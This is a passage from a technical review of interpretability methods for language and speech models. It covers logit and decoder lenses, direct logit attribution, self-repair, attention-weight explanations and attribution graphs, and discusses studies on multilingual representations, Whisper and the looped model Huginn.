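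A popular explanation is that the model translates the prompt into English, works on it in English and translates the answer back. Wendler and colleagues think it more likely that the middle layers work with concepts shared across languages, and that these concepts lie closer to English tokens than to Chinese ones because the model saw so much English. A third possibility is that the English in the readout comes mainly from the lens.

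The lens can favor an English word even when the hidden state is neutral between languages. Suppose a toy model's states have two coordinates. The first records language, with English negative and Chinese positive, and the second records how strongly the state represents a flower. Let the unembedding vector of "flower" be (−0.6, 0.8) and that of "花" be (0.9, 0.4). A middle-layer state of (0, 1) represents a flower and is neutral between the languages, but the lens gives "flower" a logit of 0.8 and "花" only 0.4. If a later layer adds 1 to the language coordinate, the logits become 0.2 for "flower" and 1.3 for "花", so the Chinese word now ranks higher.

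In this example, the middle state is closer to the English token even though it does not record English. The lens cannot distinguish this case from one in which the middle state is (−1, 1), which does record English, because "flower" ranks first in both.

Wendler and colleagues looked beyond the token ranking and measured how closely the hidden states line up with the unembedding vectors as a group. On a scale where a typical token scores 100 percent, the largest model's states scored about 20 percent until layer 70 of 80, then rose to about 30 percent as the Chinese word became the most likely token. Most of a middle-layer state therefore lies along directions that matter little for the next token. Those directions have plenty of room for concepts that belong to no language, but the measurement does not show that the model uses them this way.

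The vocabulary seems to make the readouts look more English. Only 13 percent of the Russian words in the study were single tokens, compared with 43 percent of the German and 55 percent of the French. When the model repeated a word, Chinese rose with English or before it, while in the other languages English rose first. But English also rose first for Chinese in the translation and sentence tasks, so missing tokens cannot fully explain why English comes first.

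The logit lens does not produce English tokens for every hidden state. In the first half of Llama 2's layers, its probabilities were spread almost evenly over the vocabulary. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026) applied the lens to three reasoning models. In the one that reasons in Japanese, it found mostly Japanese tokens from the early layers onward, and in the other two it found many Chinese tokens. The paper describes this evidence as suggestive rather than causal. *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (2025) applied the lens to open-ended sentences in five languages, which are closer to ordinary use than word puzzles, but any bias in the unembedding matrix W_U would affect its results too.

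### Changing the language and the script

Interventions can test whether a model uses the English-looking states. The *Global Workspace* paper reports one on a prompt that asks, in Chinese, for the opposite of "small". The J-lens gave the English words "big" and "bigger" in the middle layers, and the model answered "大" (big). When the researchers swapped the directions of those two words for those of "long" and "longer", the answer changed to "长" (long). In this example, the directions of the English words helped determine the Chinese answer, so the words were not just an artifact of the readout. The result is equally consistent with the model using English words and with it using concepts shared across languages that happen to lie near English tokens.

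The same paper shows that a language's name in a readout need not control the language of the output. The researchers gave the model passages in Spanish and swapped the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When asked for a famous author who wrote in the passage's language, the model changed its answer from García Márquez to Victor Hugo, but it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage.

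In *Language Defaults Before Content*, Qian and Scherrer (2026) used patching to separate the language of an answer from its content. They gave a model the same sentence in two translation tasks, one it did well and one it did badly, and copied the state at the last token of the first prompt into the second. As a control, they copied in a state from a prompt with a different sentence.

In the 34-layer Gemma 3 4B, patching in states from prompts that asked for an English translation began to switch the output to English at about layers 15 and 16. The control states worked just as well, so the switch did not depend on what the sentence said. Content began to transfer at layer 17. On multiple-choice reading questions, patching in the state for the same question in another language gave 22 percent accuracy at layer 16 and 71 percent at layer 17, while accuracy with states from other questions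 stayed near chance. Switches to languages other than English mostly came around layers 22 to 24, and rarely happened between closely related languages such as Norwegian Nynorsk and Swedish. The order was the same in a Qwen and a Llama model, although Llama's transitions were more gradual.

Qian and Scherrer interpret the early signal as an English default. But the prompts that supplied it asked for English, so the signal may be that request reaching the last token. The evidence better supports the conclusion that a model can represent an answer's language and content separately, which favors shared concepts over an internal English text. Qian and Scherrer also cite a 2025 patching study by Dumas, Wendler and colleagues, *Separating Tongue from Thought*, which likewise reports concept representations that do not depend on language. In their own experiments, Qian and Scherrer patched one position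 and one layer at a time, and they caution that a failed patch does not show the information is missing from the model.

Describing what the lens finds as English may also be too narrow. Gurgurov, Saji and colleagues (2026), in *The Latin Substrate*, had models rewrite Malayalam words in other scripts, such as Devanagari and Greek. In the later layers, the logit lens often gave pieces of the word in Latin letters before the target script appeared. For the Malayalam word for "tiger", the pieces were "ka", "adu" and "va", which spell the sound of the Malayalam word and are unrelated to the English one. An account based only on concepts near English words would not predict this.

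That finding relies only on the lens, but the team also intervened on the choice of script. Adding the average difference between states for Latin and non-Latin text switched the script of a model's answer and largely preserved its meaning. A difference computed from Hindi and Arabic also switched languages written in Cyrillic, Greek and Thai script into Latin letters. In Llama 3.1 8B, patching five attention heads throughout the answer was enough to turn romanized Hindi into Devanagari every time, but no comparable group of heads was responsible for Latin script.

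Gurgurov and colleagues take this as a sign that models treat Latin script as a default and switch to other scripts through a few specialized heads. The interventions show that a model can control script mostly separately from meaning. But the interventions changed the answer's script without removing the romanized fragments the lens had found, so they do not show that the model needs those fragments to write the word in Devanagari.

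## Crediting individual heads and neurons, and trusting attention weights

Direct logit attribution credits a single attention head or neuron with a share of a token's logit by passing that component's output through the unembedding matrix. A lens can't separate these contributions because it decodes the whole hidden state. The technique relies on the final hidden state being a sum of component outputs, and it assumes that whatever a component writes stays in the residual stream until the end.

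### Dividing a logit among components

Let the final state be h_L = c₁ + c₂ + … + c_n, where each c_i is the output of one component, such as a head, a neuron or the embedding. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, write the final normalization as division by σ, the root mean square of h_L, followed by multiplication by a diagonal matrix G of learned factors. If w_v is the row of W_U for token v, the token's logit is

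w_v · G h_L / σ = w_v · G c₁ / σ + w_v · G c₂ / σ + … + w_v · G c_n / σ

Each term on the right is one component's direct effect on the token.

All the terms have to be divided by the same σ, computed from the full state. Suppose a head writes 6 toward "Paris", a neuron writes 2 in the same direction, and σ is 2. Their shares of the logit are then 3 and 1. Normalizing each output by its own size would give both the same share, because it would remove the difference in size and keep only the direction.

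Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so McGrath and colleagues subtract the average logit first. Other researchers credit components for their contributions to the difference between two logits, such as those of "Paris" and "London". Both methods give no credit to components at earlier token positions, because their outputs can reach the prediction only through later attention heads.

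### A later head removes what an earlier head wrote

Suppose an early head adds 3 to a token's logit, and a later head reads that output and writes its negative:

| Run | Early head's share | Later head's share | Change in the final logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both heads intact | +3 | −3 | |
| Early head removed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Later head removed | +3 | 0 | +3 |

When a later head cancels an early head's output, direct logit attribution ranks both heads as important, although together they contribute nothing to the logit. Removing the early head has no effect, because the later head then has nothing to cancel. The early head may still have been useful, since the layers in between could read its output before the later head cancelled it, but its share of the logit doesn't measure that.

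Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found later heads removing most of an earlier head's output in GELU-4L, a four-layer model. To measure how much of a component's output b remains in a later state a, they used the ratio a·b / |b|², which is 1 if all of it remains and 0 if none does. For a first-layer head named L0H2, the ratio stayed close to 1 through the second layer and fell to nearly 0 at the third layer's attention step. Six of the eight heads in that step wrote in the direction opposite to L0H2's output, and together they typically removed about 91 percent of it.

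To check that these heads were responding to L0H2, the team subtracted its output from the states the heads used to make their value vectors. With this change, 91 percent of L0H2's output remained in the stream after the third layer's attention step, compared with 12 percent normally.

The team then wrote four prompts on which L0H2 receives a large share of the credit. One was "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", where the model correctly prefers "bottom" to "top". When the researchers replaced L0H2's input with unrelated text, its share stayed the same, so it can't have been using the cupboard or the word "top". The same replacement sharply changed the shares of the other heads with the most credit.

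This was one head in one small model, but partial erasure seems to be common in larger ones. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what adjacent layers write, over about 100,000 tokens. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, the average cosine similarity was about −0.2, mostly in the first two thirds of the layers. If the two vectors have equal length, a similarity of −0.2 means that the second removes a fifth of the first. Doubling one layer's contribution made the next layer oppose it more strongly, so the opposition is at least partly a response to what the previous layer wrote.

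Of the directions a layer writes to most, the next layer tends to cancel some almost completely and strengthen others. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that a layer writes several candidate features and the next removes those that don't fit the context, though they did not test this. Either way, the share credited to a middle layer may include content that the next layer removes. The study did not measure how much of the cancelled content would have affected the logits.

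### Direct effects and the effects of removal

One way to check a component's share of a logit, or its direct effect, is to remove the component and measure how far the logit falls. McGrath and colleagues compared the two measures in a 7-billion-parameter model, using 1,209 factual prompts such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner plays. To measure the total effect of removal, they replaced a layer's attention or feed-forward output with its output on other prompts and let the later layers respond. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, even though removal also deprives later layers of information.

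When McGrath and colleagues removed one attention layer, a later one often compensated by contributing more to the predicted token. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads. Some late feed-forward layers, which normally lower the top token's logit, also lowered it less after the removal. For middle layers, these two responses together restored about 70 percent of the lost logit. Removing an early layer had a large effect even though its direct effect was close to zero, because early layers act mainly through later ones.

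Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same kind of compensation for single attention heads on ordinary text. If a head's direct effect on the logit is 0.5 but removing the head lowers the logit by only 0.2, they count the 0.3 difference as self-repair. They measured this in Pythia-1B over a million tokens. The amount varied widely from token to token, even for the same head, and sometimes the model did better without the head.

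Perhaps 30 percent of self-repair comes from the normalization, without any later head or neuron responding. Suppose the right token has a logit of 10 and a head contributes 0.5 of it. Removing the head also makes the final state a little shorter, so the model divides by a smaller σ. If that scales the logits up by 2 percent, the new logit is 9.5 × 1.02, or 9.69, and the fall is 0.31 instead of 0.5. Direct logit attribution misses this because it holds σ fixed. The method of removal also matters. Rushing and Nanda found that replacing a head's output with zeros could raise the right token's logit even when the head's direct effect was positive.

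Removing a head with a large direct effect could therefore change little for two reasons. Later components may have erased the head's contribution before it reached the output, as with L0H2, or the contribution may have reached the output and other components replaced it after the removal. Repeating the attribution after the removal helps to distinguish the two, because a later component's negative share shrinks if it had been erasing the contribution, and a later component's positive share grows if it is replacing it.

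### Token labels for weights and features

Because each feed-forward neuron writes a fixed vector, researchers can project that vector onto the vocabulary once, without running the model, and use the top tokens as a label. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space* (2022), Geva, Caciularu and colleagues had graduate students look for patterns in the 30 highest-scoring tokens of such vectors. The top tokens for one GPT-2 vector included "drinks", "coffee", "tea" and "soda", along with "burgers" and "sushi".

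In GPT-2, 37 percent of the top tokens fit some pattern. For random vectors with the same mean and spread, the figure was 16 percent, so people find patterns in noise fairly often. But some labels do predict behaviour. Strengthening 10 of GPT-2's labelled vectors cut the toxicity of its text by almost half.

Dar, Geva and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space*, extended the projection to all of a model's weight matrices. An attention head's value and output matrices together determine what it writes when it attends to a position. The team combined these two matrices and multiplied the result by the embedding matrix on both sides to get a score for every pair of input and output tokens. GPT-2's vocabulary gives about 2.5 billion pairs per head, so they examined only the highest scores. In some heads the top pairs concerned gender, geography or pieces of words, but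 the team picked these heads by hand. They similarly analysed the query-key matrices, which determine where a head attends.

Their comparison of two BERT models trained from different random starting weights is better evidence. After projection, each layer of one model tended to match the same layer of the other, whereas the unprojected weights matched no better than chance. The projection evidently captures something both models learned. But most of the study used GPT-2, one of the two model families where Patrawala and colleagues found no cancellation between adjacent layers. A projected weight may therefore be a better guide to the output in GPT-2 than in newer models.

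Researchers label the features of sparse autoencoders in the same way. The usual method is to collect texts that activate a feature and have a language model summarize what they have in common. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, compared these summaries with labels based on projected tokens and with labels based on the tokens whose logits changed most when they amplified the feature. The summaries were better at predicting which texts would activate a feature, but the other two kinds of label were generally better at predicting how amplifying it would change the model's writing.

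A projected label can correctly describe a feature's effect on the output without showing when the feature is active. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a feature that activates on text about business competition and promotes words about war. Together, these suggest phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war", which neither label would reveal alone. In a sample of 100 features whose labels had passed both tests, the summary of the activating text and the projected label were similar for 41 and unrelated for 13. For the other 46, they complemented each other or one was more general.

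Many features have no coherent token label. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) counted a label as coherent only if the feature's top ten tokens were similar in spelling and in embedding, and its scores were concentrated on a few tokens. About a quarter of the features in two Gemma 2 models passed. The exact share depends on the thresholds Liu and Deng chose, but its trend across layers was stable. In Llama 3.1 8B, the share rose from almost none in the early layers to more than half in the last.

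Liu and Deng also tested whether the labels predict an effect by removing labelled features from the hidden state and measuring the change in the logit of each feature's top token. The median change was between 0.8 and 7.1, depending on the layer and model, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for unlabelled features of matched size. Some features instead influence where the next layer's heads attend, a role that a list of tokens would not have revealed. Removing one of these features changed the attention weights far more than removing a matched feature did.

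*From Input to Output* (2026) calls the projection a geometric proxy for a feature's effect and reports that it becomes more accurate in deeper layers. In the middle layers, neither the projected tokens nor the activating texts reliably describe what a feature does to the output. So a token label is a prediction of what would happen if the vector reached the output layer unchanged, and only an intervention can confirm it.

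### Do attention weights explain an answer?

If a model rates a film review as positive and puts most of its attention weight on "brilliant", this does not necessarily mean that "brilliant" produced the rating. Attention weights seem easier to interpret than projected vectors because they are already percentages attached to words.

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested whether attention weights show which words matter to the output. They used recurrent networks with a single layer of attention, an older design. They compared the weights with two other measures of a word's importance: the gradient of the output, and the change in the output after deleting the word. Those two measures agreed well with each other, but the attention weights correlated only weakly with either. They also shuffled the weights, then searched for the most different weights that would leave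 the output nearly unchanged, and for many texts they found very different ones.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that the search set the weights separately for each text and ignored the parameters that compute them, so it could find combinations that no trained model would produce. They instead trained a complete second model to match the first model's predictions while using attention weights as different from the first model's as possible. They then gave the weights to a simpler network that processes each word separately. *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that the second model's adversarial weights performed less reliably than the ones a model learns normally.

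The original weights therefore contained information about the task that the substitutes lacked. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) tried the same adversarial training on question answering and on judging whether one sentence follows from another, but could not produce clearly different weights. How freely the weights can vary seems to depend on the task. Jain and Wallace showed that other weights can give the same answer, a weaker conclusion than their title suggests.

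Modern language models have many layers of attention, and after a few of them the state at "brilliant" also contains information from earlier words, so a weight on that position is not necessarily a weight on that word. Similar weights can also accompany opposite behaviour. *Semantic Gravity Wells* measured a model's attention to its instruction when told to avoid a word. At the moment of answering, the forbidden word in the instruction received 1.1 percent of the attention when the model broke the rule and 1.2 percent when it obeyed, and "Do not" received 0.6 percent in both cases. These are averages over all heads, so they could hide a difference in a few important heads.

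### High weights that move little

A head multiplies each weight by a value vector, so a large weight on a short vector moves little. In 2020, Kobayashi and colleagues proposed measuring the length of the weighted vector instead of the weight alone. In this made-up example, the two measures give opposite rankings:

| Position | Attention weight | Length of the vector before weighting | Length after weighting |
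|---|---|---|---|
| First token | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.045 |
| "France" | 0.10 | 2 | 0.2 |

The first row is typical of an attention sink, like the first token in Cancedda's study of Llama 2. In many models that token is a marker that begins every text, so its state is the same whatever follows. A head that puts 90 percent of its weight there therefore moves almost no information about the prompt.

The weight on the sink still has an effect, because a head's weights sum to one. Moving weight from the sink to "France" would increase what the head copies from "France". A heat map of attention weights therefore shows more about how active a head is than about what it contributes, unless the researcher also measures the value vectors.

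### Holding the attention pattern fixed

Attention also makes it hard to trace credit back through a model, because each head's weights depend on the hidden states. Many methods avoid this by running the model once and treating the resulting weights as constants. With the normalization fixed as well, a head at one position adds

Σ_j α_j W_O W_V x_j

where α_j is the frozen weight on position j, x_j is the normalized state there, and W_V and W_O are the head's value and output matrices. The formula is linear in the states, so doubling a feature at position j doubles what the head carries from it. As with a logit, the total then divides exactly into shares. One variant of the J-lens freezes attention for the same reason.

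Anthropic's attribution graphs, introduced in early 2025, use this approach to map a model's computation on one prompt. The method replaces the feed-forward steps with transcoders, networks that imitate those steps using features, most of which are inactive at any given time. Each node in the graph is an active feature, and each edge shows how much one feature contributes to another.

These graphs show what the heads moved but not why they attended where they did. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt". Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally", and the original graph has a strong edge from the earlier "Sally" to that answer. It does not show why the model picked "Sally" over any other word in the text. Similarly, on a multiple-choice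 question with the answer B, the graph shows the model copying "B" from the list of options, but not how it chose that option.

### Why a head attends where it does

Kamath and colleagues' solution is to divide up the attention score, the number that a head gives to a pair of positions before the softmax. A single matrix W_QK, which combines the head's query and key matrices, gives the score as x_q · W_QK x_k. If both states are sums of features, x_q = Σ a_i f_i and x_k = Σ b_j g_j, then

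score = Σ_i Σ_j a_i b_j (f_i · W_QK g_j)

plus terms for biases and for whatever the features fail to capture. Each term is the contribution of one pair of features.

For example, suppose the prompt mentions "Aunt Mary Sue" and later ends with "Aunt Mary". At the second "Mary", the query side might contain a "Mary" feature of strength 2 and a "name of an aunt or uncle" feature of strength 1. The state at "Sue" might contain a "follows Mary" feature of strength 3 and the same aunt-or-uncle feature of strength 1. If W_QK gives 0.5 to the pair "Mary" and "follows Mary", 1 to the aunt-or-uncle pair, and 0 to the mixed pairs, the score is 2 × 3 × 0.5 + 1 × 1 × 1, or 4. Three quarters of the score comes from the first pair, which reflects that "Sue" followed "Mary" earlier. In the real model, Kamath and colleagues found that both matching pairs contributed strongly and the mixed pairs only weakly.

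The team also needed to know which heads carried each edge in a graph. Information can pass between distant layers through an enormous number of chains of heads, so they trained a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream at every layer and traced features only from one layer to the next. This leaves a single attention step on each edge. However, the feed-forward steps are no longer linear, so the credit assigned through them may hold only for the prompt in question.

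On the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the important heads attended to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. Kamath and colleagues reduced the aunt-or-uncle feature at "Sally", but only where those heads compute their attention scores. Haiku then stopped repeating "Sally" and suggested common names for aunts. This required changing between 3 and 10 percent of the model's heads. When the researchers froze the attention patterns of all other heads, changing fewer than half as many was enough, which they interpret as a sign of the Hydra effect.

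Another case shows how much the choice of head can matter. Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. In both cases, the features that lead to the answer receive strong input from broadly similar features at "banana", but through different heads. One group of heads attends to "banana" when the color fits, and another when it doesn't. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one on the query side of these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads seem to help check sums such as 18 + 5 = 23. The team found no clear sign that the model first recalls the right color or computes the sum and then compares it with the one given.

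Other methods, which don't depend on the same graphs, look for the parts of a hidden state that attract attention. Franco and Crovella (2025), in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, identify low-dimensional signals that components write into the stream and that make a head attend to a particular token. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) splits the space of queries and keys into a few interpretable parts and measures how much each adds to the attention score. In Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 4B, it finds parts that represent categories of words and parts that link related items in a text.

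Explaining a score only partly explains the attention weight, because the softmax makes each weight depend on the scores at every position. If a pair of features adds 2 to the score of every position, the weights don't change. A head may attend to "Sally" mainly because something lowered the scores of the other words. Kamath and colleagues can list negative contributions at every position, but they have to pick out the important ones by hand. On the multiple-choice question, they found that heads attend to the option marked by a "correct answer" feature, and that moving this feature to another option changed Haiku's answer. They could not fully trace what determines which option gets the feature, because much of the input from other positions lay in the part of the hidden state that their autoencoders failed to reconstruct.

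## Passing early states through the model's own decoder

Multiplying by the unembedding matrix W_U is only the last step of a model's output computation. Some methods use more of that computation by running an early state through whole trained layers before reading it. This can correct a coordinate mismatch that makes the logit lens fail, such as the quarter turn in the Mars example. A full decoder can also generate sentences or images. But the trained layers can add their own learned knowledge and tendencies to the readout.

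### Text from the middle of an encoder

Many translation and speech recognition systems use an encoder-decoder transformer. The encoder turns the whole input into hidden states, and the decoder writes the output token by token while attending to them. The logit lens works only on the decoder, because no residual stream connects the encoder to W_U. Langedijk, Mohebbi and colleagues (2023), in *DecoderLens*, instead let the decoder attend to a middle layer of the encoder. For an input x and encoder layer i,

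DecoderLens(x, i) = Dec(norm(Enc_i(x)))

where norm is the encoder's final normalization. At the last layer this gives the model's ordinary output. At earlier layers the decoder receives states of a kind it never met in training.

In the first experiment, Flan-T5, a general-purpose language model, had to name the capitals of 193 countries. With normally capitalized prompts, some middle layers gave more correct answers than the last layer in all three model sizes. With lowercase prompts, the last layer was best. When asked about Colombia, the 3-billion-parameter model repeated the question at layers 3 and 8, named Bogotá at layer 12, gave "Buenos Aires" at layer 19 and returned to "bogota" at layer 24.

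Langedijk and colleagues conclude that Flan-T5 encodes geographical information better in its middle layers. However, the decoder is also a trained language model. If the layer 12 states represent only the question of what Colombia's capital is, the decoder can produce "Bogotá" from its own weights. The result would then show that the decoder can read the question from layer 12, and the encoder may never have computed the answer.

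Their second task makes it easier to separate the two parts. They trained a small model to read a logical formula and write truth values that make it true. With at most five variables, each true, false or left out, there are 3⁵ − 1 = 242 possible answers in the correct format. On average, 29 percent of these satisfy a given formula. Readouts from the embedding layer and the first two encoder layers were right less often than that, yet nearly all were in the correct format. Even when the team fed the decoder random noise, it wrote variables and truth values in the right order, so the format comes from the decoder.

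Answers decoded from layer 3 did better than chance. For a formula that requires exactly one of "not a" and "not d" to hold, the layer 3 answer wrongly made both variables false, as if each negated variable had been handled separately. The layer 4 answer was correct. A decoder that was only writing plausible answers would be unlikely to make errors that match the formula's negations.

In translation, the early readouts were fluent but mostly unrelated to the source. One English sentence described a man named Siminoff appearing on a television shopping channel. Layer 1 of the 12-layer encoder produced a grammatical French sentence about pausing a conversation, layer 4 produced a statement that a channel had been put up for sale, and Siminoff's name first appeared at layer 5. The speech recognizer Whisper showed a similar pattern. In one example, its medium-sized version produced no text from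 the first seven of 24 layers and unrelated words from the next seven. Layer 15 produced nearly the whole sentence, but with "not news" instead of "not in use", an error that persisted until layer 20.

### Pictures from a text encoder

In a text-to-image system, a text encoder turns the prompt into hidden states, and a diffusion model turns random noise into a picture while attending to those states. In *Diffusion Lens*, Toker, Orgad and colleagues (2024) gave the diffusion model states from an intermediate layer of the encoder. They applied the encoder's final normalization first, since the pictures were meaningless without it. They tested every fourth layer of the encoders in Stable Diffusion and Deep Floyd, and had human annotators and GPT-4V answer roughly 66,000 questions about what the pictures showed.

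In Deep Floyd, single objects appeared between layers 4 and 16, objects with a specified color between 16 and 20, and pairs of colored objects between 20 and 24. For "A cake on a cloud", layer 8 produced a cake decorated with a cloud, layer 20 produced a cake with clouds for frosting, and only the last layer put the cake on the cloud. Common animals such as the kangaroo appeared as early as layer 8, while uncommon ones such as the dik-dik, a small antelope, mostly appeared only in the top layers. These results cover prompts that the full system drew correctly. In about 80 percent of its failures on simple prompts, an earlier layer had produced a correct picture.

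Toker and colleagues infer that the encoder needs more layers to represent uncommon concepts. The diffusion model could also cause the difference. It has probably seen many kangaroos in training, so it may be able to draw one from a vague state, but it would need a precise state to draw a dik-dik. When the prompt was "A black bird and a green bear", the bear came out black at every layer. Toker and colleagues suggest that the common phrase "black bear" biases the model, but here too we can't tell from the pictures whether the bias is in the text encoder or the diffusion model.

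The diffusion model's weights are the same for every layer, so with the same starting noise, any difference between two layers' pictures must come from the states. That difference doesn't show whether the later state contains more information or is only easier for the diffusion model to use. *Decoding Vision Transformers* (2025) applies the same idea to image encoders and makes pictures of the contributions of individual submodules.

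### Two readings of one state in Huginn

Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025) built Huginn, a 3.5-billion-parameter language model, to reason in its hidden states instead of in written steps (*Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*). Two opening layers process the prompt, four layers (R1 to R4) then run in a loop, and two closing layers, called the coda, prepare the result for W_U. The loop starts from a random vector, and R1 receives the processed prompt in every round.

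Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, ran the loop 16 times, which makes 68 layer steps in all. They gave Huginn short sums such as (9 + 8) * 2 and told it to write only the answer. After every step, they read the state s at the last token with the logit lens and with a second method, the coda lens:

CodaLens(s) = softmax(W_U norm(C(norm(s))))

where C stands for the two coda layers. They then averaged, over 100 questions, the rank that each lens gave to the token Huginn finally predicted.

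The ranks swung widely within every round, and the two lenses moved in opposite directions. With the logit lens, the predicted token ranked well after R1, R2 and R3 and very badly after R4. With the coda lens, it ranked well after R4 and badly after the other three. These are the top five tokens for one question in the last round:

| Layer | Logit lens | Coda lens |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | 5, 3, 1, answer, None | answer, answers, tru, clarification, spa |
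| R2 | 5, 3, 6, unity, answer | answer, answers, Answer, answering, tru |
| R3 | 5, 3, unity, 6, 1 | 5, answer, 6, 7, 3 |
| R4 | inc, unity, friendships, igne, impulse | 6, 5, 1, 7, 2 |

The logit lens finds the numbers after R1 and R2 but not after R4, while the coda lens recovers them after R4 but not after R1 or R2. A researcher using only one lens might therefore wrongly conclude that R4 erases the numbers, or that R1 and R2 contain none. Although the coda is the stronger decoder, it is not better on every state, because it received only the output of R4 during training.

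Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, offer a possible reason why the layers differ so much. They found that in Huginn the state after each looped layer approaches its own fixed point, a vector that no longer changes from one round to the next. If the states after R1 to R4 approach four different fixed points, a decoder trained on one layer's states may not work on the others.

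The coda lens has an advantage after R4 because it gives exactly what Huginn would output if the loop stopped there. The coda was also trained on such states, since Huginn's training varied the number of rounds at random. In *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models*, Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues (2026) argue that reading a looped model at the end of a round therefore requires no approximation. They found that Huginn's top token was already final after the first round for 33 percent of answer tokens, and that it took 8 to 11 of the 16 rounds to reach 90 percent.

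This makes the coda lens a sound way to tell when the output is settled. It is less informative about what the state itself contains, because the coda's two layers may finish the arithmetic and their attention can bring in information from earlier tokens. After the sixteenth round, the coda reading of R4 is the model's output, so the predicted token must rank first.

The poor logit lens results after R4 may not hold for other text. In *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, Wang and Reid (2026) applied W_U directly to Huginn's states on eight chat prompts. Through most of the loop, the top token matched the one Huginn generated at 15 to 25 percent of positions. The probability of the correct token was highest after R4, the last layer of each round, where Lu and colleagues found the logit lens least useful. The two studies used different prompts and measures, and neither resolves the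 disagreement.

Lu and colleagues also looked for hidden steps in the calculation. They took 67 questions that Huginn answered correctly, such as 2 * 3 + 1, and tracked the ranking of the intermediate result, 6, and the final result, 7. If the model worked in steps, the 6 should have risen before the 7. Both rose quickly in the first rounds, and the final result was usually ahead. In most examples the order reversed at about the sixth round, but Lu and colleagues don't explain why.

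They conclude that there is little evidence of hidden step-by-step reasoning. The coda lens is a weak test of this, because the coda was trained to produce the next token and may discard an intermediate result, much as the tuned lens does. But a behavioral test also supports their conclusion. On a set of grade-school word problems, Huginn's accuracy without written steps stayed below 5 percent even with 256 rounds, compared with 25 percent under strict scoring when it wrote the steps out.

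Even a correct readout may show an answer that the model does not keep. From a chosen round onward, Wang and Reid fed the loop information from a prompt that differed from the original by one word, without editing the existing state. The final answer switched to the new prompt's answer in all 30 configurations, even when the swap came at round 12. Huginn evidently recomputes its answer from the prompt as it loops. *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026), another study of looped transformers, accordingly pairs its lens readings with interventions on the same states.

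### What a fluent decoder can add

The clearest cases of invented content come from speech models. In *Beyond Transcription*, Glazer, Segal-Feldman and colleagues (2025) applied the DecoderLens procedure to 400 recordings in English, Spanish and Chinese. Decoding from layers 20 to 27 of Whisper's 32-layer encoder sometimes produced a sentence that began like the recording but then departed from it. For a recording that began "Yes, I need repose", decoding from layer 26 produced "Yes, I need to go to the bathroom".

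Qwen2-Audio, which connects Whisper's encoder to a much larger language model, produced "Kids are talking by the door" from at least one layer for 390 of the 400 recordings. Glazer and colleagues suspect that the model memorized the phrase from a dataset of emotional speech. Whatever its origin, the phrase appears for almost every recording, so it can't be used to tell what any one of them contains.

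A decoder can also override information that the state contains. Suppose a speaker says "white lice", and the state favors "lice" over "rice" by 10 to 1. If the decoder has learned from ordinary text to favor "rice" after "white" by 50 to 1, and it multiplies the two odds, it will write "rice" at odds of 5 to 1, even though the state favors "lice".

Glazer and colleagues tested Whisper on 700 synthetic sentences of this kind, and it wrote the more plausible word in 153 of them. They replaced the outputs of individual components with outputs from a run on white noise. In 136 of the 153, at least one replacement restored the spoken word. Replacements in the encoder worked about as often as replacements in the decoder, so the bias toward "rice" doesn't come from the decoder alone.

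Whisper invents text even when its decoder receives the final encoder states it was trained on. Wang, Alhmoud and colleagues (2025), in *Calm-Whisper*, played Whisper 8,732 clips of city noise, and it produced text for 99.97 percent of them, most often "so". Masking three of the decoder's 20 self-attention heads cut that rate to 24 percent, although errors on clear speech rose from 2.1 to 3.6 percent. Much of the invented text therefore depends on the decoder, but the encoder's states also matter. Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026), in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, substantially reduced the invented text by changing only those states.

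### Separating the state's content from the decoder's

The simplest control is to give the decoder states that cannot contain the content and count how often the content appears anyway. Langedijk and colleagues used noise, which was enough to show where the format came from. States from the same layer on unrelated inputs are a stricter control because they have that layer's typical statistics. If Whisper's decoder still produces text about a bathroom when given layer 26 states from an unrelated recording, that content comes from the decoder.

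This control would not settle the case of Colombia. Replacing the states with those from a question about Peru should change the answer to Lima whether the encoder has retrieved the capital or only represented the question. To tell these apart, the decoder must not know the capitals:

| What the middle layer contains | Readout with states from the Peru question | Readout of the Colombia states by a decoder that knows no capitals |
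|---|---|---|
| The capital itself | Lima | Bogotá |
| Only the question | Lima | Wrong or no answer |
| Neither, and the decoder gives a stock answer | Still Bogotá | Any stock answer |

Researchers could create the situation in the last column with invented facts, as Li and colleagues did. They would freeze the decoder's weights and train only the encoder on made-up countries and their capitals. If a middle layer's readout then gave the right capital for many of these countries, that information must have come from the encoder. As with the logit lens, a failure would not show that the capital was missing.

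## Patchscopes and SelfIE: asking the model to describe an inserted state

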